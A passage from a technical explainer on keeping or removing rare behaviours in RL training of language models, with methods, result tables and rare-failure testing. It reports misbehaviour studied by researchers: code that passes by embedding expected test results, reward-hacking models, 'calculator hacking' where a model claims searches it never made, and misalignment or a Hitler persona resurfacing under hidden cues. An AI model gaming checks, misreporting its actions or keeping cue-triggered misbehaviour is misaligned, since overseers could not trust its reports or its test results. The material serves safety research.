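where τ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose four correct answers have probabilities in the ratio 4:4:1:1. GRPO gives each of them 25% of the push. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives the two likelier answers 17.5% each and the other two 32.5% each. In long answers, whole-text probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. Unless the code normalises for length, nearly all of the second term would then go to the single least likely answer.

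Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@64 | UCPO: pass@1 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. It lowered pass@1 by 2 points in the smallest model and by almost nothing in the others. Training took about as long as with GRPO. The headline gain of 10 points on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30, so the averages are better evidence. Lochab and colleagues also measured the fraction of equations in each correct solution that were absent from the others. This fraction rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO, so the solutions became more varied.

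Two simpler methods had discouraging results in the same comparison. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered the variety of equations to 0.154, probably because it rewards randomness of any kind. Training directly for pass@k raised average pass@64 in all three models, but never above UCPO's, and it lowered pass@1 by 5 to 7 points.

Neither inverse probability scaling nor UCPO can reinforce a behaviour that is missing from the group. If different behaviours survive in repeated runs, larger groups are a better first step. If behaviours disappear late in training, after accuracy on new problems has levelled off, the easiest remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint. Another option is F-GRPO, which gives less weight to problems the model already solves easily. In Lochab and colleagues' tests, it raised pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points over GRPO but lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

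### When the choice of divergence may be at fault

Several groups blame reverse KL for the loss of variety and train with other divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues take the filtered model as the target, so they aim to keep correct answers in their base proportions rather than make them equal. Each output gets the training signal

( target(y)/p(y) )^(1 − α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10. Wrong answers have a target probability of zero and always get −1. Suppose the target gives a correct answer four times the probability that the current model does. The signal is 3 at α = 0, 1 at α = 0.5 and 0.001 at α = 0.999. Near α = 1, all correct answers therefore get almost the same signal, as in ordinary RLVR, while a low α strongly favours those that the model has begun to neglect. The limit α = 0 corresponds to forward KL from the target, and α = 1 to reverse KL. (Li and colleagues number their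 α-divergences the other way round.)

These are some of the results on the 200 test theorems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |

Changing α controls the balance between accuracy and coverage well. It is less clear that the method beats simpler ones, since each point of pass@256 is only two theorems. α = 0.25 beats GRPO with a large β by three theorems and 1.3 points of pass@1, and α = 0.9 does about as well as the bonus for unlikely proofs. At α = 0.25 the model still fails 38% of the time, so it is far from the filtered model, which never fails.

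Li and colleagues' method, diversity-preserving hybrid RL (DPH-RL), trains the model to retain what it could already do. Before training, the initial model attempts each problem eight times. Problems that it nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set, and the rest go into an exploration set. Training on the exploration set uses the reward with no KL penalty. Training on the rehearsal set uses no reward, only a penalty for moving away from the initial model's stored correct answers. With forward KL, this penalty equals the SFT loss on those answers plus a constant. Training doesn't require running a reference model, so the main extra computation is the initial sampling.

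Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on the BIRD benchmark, then also tested on Spider, a different set of databases, and on mathematics. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks its most likely token.

| Training | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
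| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, forward KL preserved no more than the reverse KL penalty did. The large differences were on Spider and mathematics, so the strongest reason to use DPH-RL is to protect old skills. The methods also differ in more than the divergence, because DPH-RL penalises the model only on problems it had mastered and only for losing correct answers.

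Rehearsing more problems keeps more variety but eventually lowers accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied both rehearsal and the reward to all 8,958 problems, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the initial model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They recommend rehearsing only the problems that the initial model solved in all eight attempts. Rehearsing these 692 problems gave 61.4% greedy accuracy and 73.5% pass@16.

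*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a third method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO). For each group of sampled answers, DMPO sets target probabilities proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is a temperature. It then adds a penalty to the GRPO loss, equal to the average squared difference between these targets and the model's relative probabilities within the group. DMPO uses squared error instead of forward KL, the more natural choice, because the gradient of forward KL can explode when the model gives an answer almost no probability, whereas the squared error stays bounded.

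DMPO can match only the answers in the sampled group, so it can't recover a behaviour that sampling has missed. It also measures the model's preferences by average log-probability per token, which greatly understates the imbalance between long answers. Suppose two 1,000-token answers have averages of −0.2 and −0.5. The first is e³⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, but DMPO treats the model's preference as 57 to 43.

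On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality relative to a strong heuristic was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. When the problems came as images, it was 43.1% with DMPO and 38.4% with GRPO. DMPO also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. These results suggest that the model explored more during training, but solution quality doesn't measure how many kinds of solution the trained model still produces.

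#### Why these gains don't contradict the warning about forward KL

GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward KL penalty needn't produce a model that covers every good behaviour. Their warning concerns the objective average reward − β·KL(p₀, p), with both terms applied to the same prompts. None of the three methods, in its standard form, uses this objective. Kruszewski and colleagues train directly toward a fixed target without a separate reward term, and there minimising forward KL has its usual meaning. DPH-RL applies the reward and the penalty to different problems, so the two never act on answers to the same prompt. DMPO matches a new target in each group and doesn't use forward KL in its loss.

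The warning also concerns the optimum, but the reported gains come from runs of limited length, which may stop far from it. In such runs, rehearsal can keep a behaviour common enough to sample. GX-Chen and colleagues got their own best chat results by combining forward KL with MARA, so they don't reject forward KL either.

### When the data are preference pairs

DPO usually trains on the best and worst of several responses, as scored by a reward model, so it can leave out a good response that scores slightly below the best. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes only how developers choose these pairs. The model writes a pool of responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the most unusual response among those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the least unusual among those scoring near the bottom.

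A single percentage determines the width of both sets. If scores run from 2 to 10 and the percentage is 25%, the top set starts at 8 and the bottom set ends at 4. At 0%, the method is ordinary DPO. Developers can decide what counts as unusual using the model's own probabilities, word frequencies or another language model's judgement.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than 10% were called Astrid. The researchers scored diversity as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid outputs. When both methods sampled fresh responses during training, DivPO with word frequencies improved average diversity by up to 45.6% over DPO and also improved quality. In a story-writing task, it increased diversity by 74.6% with similar win rates.

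The persona result is partly expected, because the training criterion favoured rare words and the test counted distinct words. The task's reward was also unusually simple, with every valid output scoring 1. DivPO therefore rejected common but good answers, and the researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to limit the damage to quality. With a learned reward model, the most unusual high-scoring response may be one that the model has scored too highly, so it is worth reading a sample of the preferred answers before training.

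DivPO suits creative tasks, where almost any good new answer is welcome. Soft preference learning and preference matching are more direct ways to preserve a real split in people's opinions.

### When to let a behaviour disappear

Most of these methods reward rarity among high-scoring outputs, so they also amplify rare ways of cheating. Suppose a coding model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Nine are honest solutions, six fail, and one passes only because it contains the expected test results. Inverse probability scaling, applied by type of solution, gives each honest solution a reward of 1.8 and the cheat a reward of 16. MARA and UCPO would also favour the cheat if it were less likely than the honest solutions. Developers should therefore ensure that such outputs earn no reward before adding any of these methods.

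Sinha and colleagues caution that more diversity can also preserve undesirable behaviours if the reward doesn't penalise them enough, and they recommend toxicity filters for drug design. A low α or a large β also leaves more failures in place. Kruszewski and colleagues consider this a small risk in theorem proving, where Lean rejects every bad proof, but a more serious one when the check represents a rule about the model's conduct. A developer who needs to eliminate a behaviour should accept some loss of variety elsewhere.

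Errors aren't worth keeping either, even though they raise most diversity scores. Li and colleagues therefore restrict rehearsal to correct answers. When a question has no automatic check, someone has to judge whether a minority answer is a reasonable alternative or a mistake.

Some harmless variety is unwelcome too. Few users want an assistant that writes dates in two formats or gives two customers different accounts of the same refund policy. If people want the alternative only when they ask for it, it is better to train the model to have a consistent default and to give the alternative when a prompt requests it. Giving the alternative in a random 10% of responses would mostly reach people who didn't ask for it.

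### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour that scores slightly lower disappears, and does so faster at small β | β is too small for the reward gap | Cap the reward, then raise β |
| Good behaviours keep the base model's lopsided ratio | The optimum is narrow | MARA, or a fixed bonus for the minority |
| The same minority shrinks in every run, despite an equal pass rate | Training favours frequent answers | UCPO, or IPS-GRPO if outcomes are easy to count |
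| Different behaviours survive in different runs | Groups are too small | More answers per prompt |
| Shares keep falling after accuracy on new problems levels off | Overtraining | An earlier checkpoint |
| Old skills decline on other tasks | Training no longer exercises them | A lower learning rate, then DPH-RL |
| Creative answers become alike after DPO | Pairs ignore good but unusual answers | DivPO |
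| Variety is already low before RL | The SFT data are too narrow | More varied SFT examples |

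## Judging whether an unwanted minority behaviour is gone

A developer may want to remove a minority behaviour, such as cheating on tests or complying with dangerous requests. Training with a KL penalty can't remove it completely, even in theory, because the optimum is the tilted distribution, whose factor exp(reward/β) is above zero for any finite reward and positive β. Suppose the behaviour has a 1% share and earns a reward 1 lower than everything else. The optimum reduces its share to 0.37% at β = 1, about 5 in 10 million at β = 0.1 and 2 in 100 billion at β = 0.05. Dropping the penalty doesn't produce an exact zero either, because the softmax function gives every token some probability.

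Real training runs may leave much more of an unwanted behaviour than the optimum does, because training lowers a behaviour's probability directly only when the model produces it. A behaviour with a share of one in a million appears in about one in 125,000 groups of 8 answers. Progress also slows in the softmax table described earlier, even with exact gradients. With no penalty and a reward of 0 for the unwanted output and 1 for everything else, a small share shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so cutting it from 1% to one in a million takes roughly 10,000 times as long as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

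### How context can raise a small share

An unwanted behaviour with a tiny share on ordinary prompts may have a larger share on others. Wolf and colleagues model this with a mixture of two components, in which the ill-behaved one has share w. They assume that each further sentence of text typical of the ill-behaved component raises that component's log-odds by at least d on average. (They call this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Log-odds that start near −log(1/w) then reach zero, which means even odds, after about log(1/w)/d sentences.

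Their theorem makes this precise. Let γ be a negative number that the ill-behaved component's average score never exceeds, whatever the context. Then for any ε above zero, some context of length

(1/d) · ( log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Cutting w from 1% to one in a million triples the first term, from 4.6 to 13.8. The other two terms don't change, so at ε = 0.1 the whole length only about doubles. Generating 100 answers and releasing the best one adds log(100)/d to the length, which is the same protection as a hundredfold cut in w.

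Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama 2 models that log(1/w) was between 18 and 30 for the behaviours they tested. That corresponds to shares between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, which are far too small to find by ordinary sampling, yet a few sentences of context brought out the behaviour. The estimated shares are doubtful, because any mismatch between the true ill-behaved component and the fine-tuned copy used in its place could make w look smaller than it is.

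Wolf and colleagues also found that d was about five times larger in the RLHF model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that RLHF generally makes an unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the rest, so each sentence of context has more effect.

#### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem applies only if the evidence keeps accumulating. Suppose context can add at most 10 to the log-odds, because the two components respond alike after that. A behaviour with a 1% share could still reach 99.6%, but one with a share of one in a million could reach only 2.2%. Cutting the share would then give real protection. Limiting prompt length has a similar effect if d is small.

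The ill-behaved component also has to stay ill-behaved in every context. A language model gives almost any bad sentence some probability, but a few improbable sentences don't make up a component that behaves badly throughout a conversation.

A more basic doubt is whether the theorem applies to chat models. It treats the prompt as text the model might have written itself, so Bayes' rule determines how the shares change. But chat training normally adjusts only the model's replies, and developers can include hostile prompts and reward good replies to them. The trained model need not treat a hostile prompt as evidence about its own character. Such training could break the link between w on ordinary prompts and w on hostile ones, though it would have to work on prompts that developers hadn't thought of.

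The result also covers only the model's next sentence, not separate filters on inputs or outputs. It is best read as a warning that the behaviour's low share on ordinary prompts gives little protection against someone who can choose the context.

### Fixes that leave a behaviour behind a cue

Context can unintentionally bring back an unwanted behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several common remedies for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and applied a remedy during or after that training. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times each, and had other models judge the answers. They repeated the questions with a cue that made the prompt resemble the training data.

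| Remedy | Model | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 80% harmless chat data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing in 80% harmless chat data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Presenting the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |

For GPT-4o in the first row, the cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70. The answers were broadly misaligned and had no particular connection to code. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the teaching cue, so the cue alone doesn't explain the third row. GPT-4o showed little of the effect in that row, at 0.3%.

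The last row is much weaker evidence that a fix only hides a behaviour. The three training runs produced about 2,400 answers in each condition, so 0.41% is about ten answers, which came from two of the eight questions. Later training on harmless data seems to have removed most of the behaviour in both conditions, whereas mixing in the harmless data from the start removed it mainly on the kinds of questions a general test would include.

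Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it by default. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. In one experiment, a small part of the training data had taught GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a formatting cue appeared. It did so in 31% of answers to a question about its name when trained without inoculation, while most of the inoculated models did so rarely or never. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some instructions that a tester would struggle to guess also brought the persona back, such as ones that shared only a few words with the original or had the opposite meaning, though the results varied greatly between runs.

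Two features of modern training reduced the rate of misaligned answers. On a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 11.6% of the time when it had written the examples itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

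These experiments all used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often RL leaves a behaviour that appears only when a cue is present. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a case from a realistic RL pipeline. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat on their rewards and trained them with RLHF on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

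A rate measured on general prompts can also be a poor guide to the rate in the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. They converted the rates to positions on a standard bell curve and plotted the rate in each other domain against the rate in the training domain. The points lay close to a straight line, which was much the same across models and training settings, but its slope depended on which layers they trained. With training on medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 for only the last three.

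Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of answers inside the training domain and 0.1% outside it, on a line with a slope of 0.37. If the inside rate rose to 90%, the outside rate would rise to only 1.6%. Mukherjee and colleagues studied models learning a bad behaviour, so we don't yet know whether the same lines describe its removal.

Searching the training data for bad examples may not reveal the cues, because the data can look harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), training a model to assert false claims that it still represented as false made it broadly misaligned. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the training datasets.

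### What a clean test establishes

If an unwanted behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent samples, its rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the 3/N rule. This limit applies only to the distribution of prompts in the test, and only if the grader catches every case. If the grader catches half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.06%.

Repeated answers to the same prompts aren't independent samples of the whole distribution. Suppose a behaviour appears in every answer to 1% of prompts and nowhere else. A test with 100 prompts and 100 answers to each has a 37% chance of missing it completely, even though the behaviour's average rate is over 30 times the upper limit that 10,000 clean samples would imply if they were independent.

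Even a valid upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no failures, yet a rate of one in a million still gives about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures.

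A tester who knows which cue triggers the behaviour can detect it with far fewer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the cue, and the model shows the behaviour in half its answers to those prompts. A general test with 10,000 prompts would miss the behaviour 61% of the time, although a billion uses would produce about 50,000 cases. Ten prompts that contain the cue would reveal it 99.9% of the time. Tests should therefore include prompts that resemble each part of the fine-tuning data, and use the system prompts and tools that users will have.

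#### Sampling the same request many times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. For each question, they compared the most likely answer with 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | Questions with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
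| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 10% of the questions even if a model never did anything harmful. Errors at that rate could account for about half of Olmo's increase, but the increases for the Llama and Qwen models would still be large after allowing for them.

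Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They draw answers from a version of the model they altered to misbehave more often, then reweight them to estimate how often the original model misbehaves. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and can underestimate the rate if the altered model rarely misbehaves in the ways the original would.

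Rewording a question without hostile intent could change the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15% under the worst of 25 rewordings. Direct sampling can't confirm the lower figure, and picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the change, but a clean result on one wording is still weak evidence about the others.

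#### Testing on real conversations

Ordinary tests often don't resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried an alternative at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of bad replies as their forecast of the new model's rate after release.

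This also addresses the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Among categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences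 between the simulated and real environments.

The evaluation of GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, but it was expected to detect only those occurring at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, a threshold set beforehand. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Similarly, a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

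### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to larger numbers of prompts than can be tested directly. If p is the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour, their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has p = 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1%. −log p has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, p is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale.

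In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values.

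Most of these tests used the probability of one prewritten harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the total probability of a harmful answer. They report accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but the seen and unseen prompts were rewordings of the same 309 questions, split at random, so most questions probably appeared in both groups. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also proposes using its own estimates as inputs to these forecasts.

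The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes the test prompts represent deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that it can be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of high-risk prompt missing from the test, because the line then describes only the other prompts. It can also be too low when the highest risks grow faster than a straight line predicts.

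They tested eleven models on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make the forecast more accurate. In a small Qwen model, this reduced the squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that such training could also lower the measured risk without making the model safer, so a developer would need to check the result with other tests.

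Prompts that contain a cue from a small part of the training data are a plausible example of the missing kind. A forecast based on general prompts would not reveal them, however carefully the developer fitted the line.
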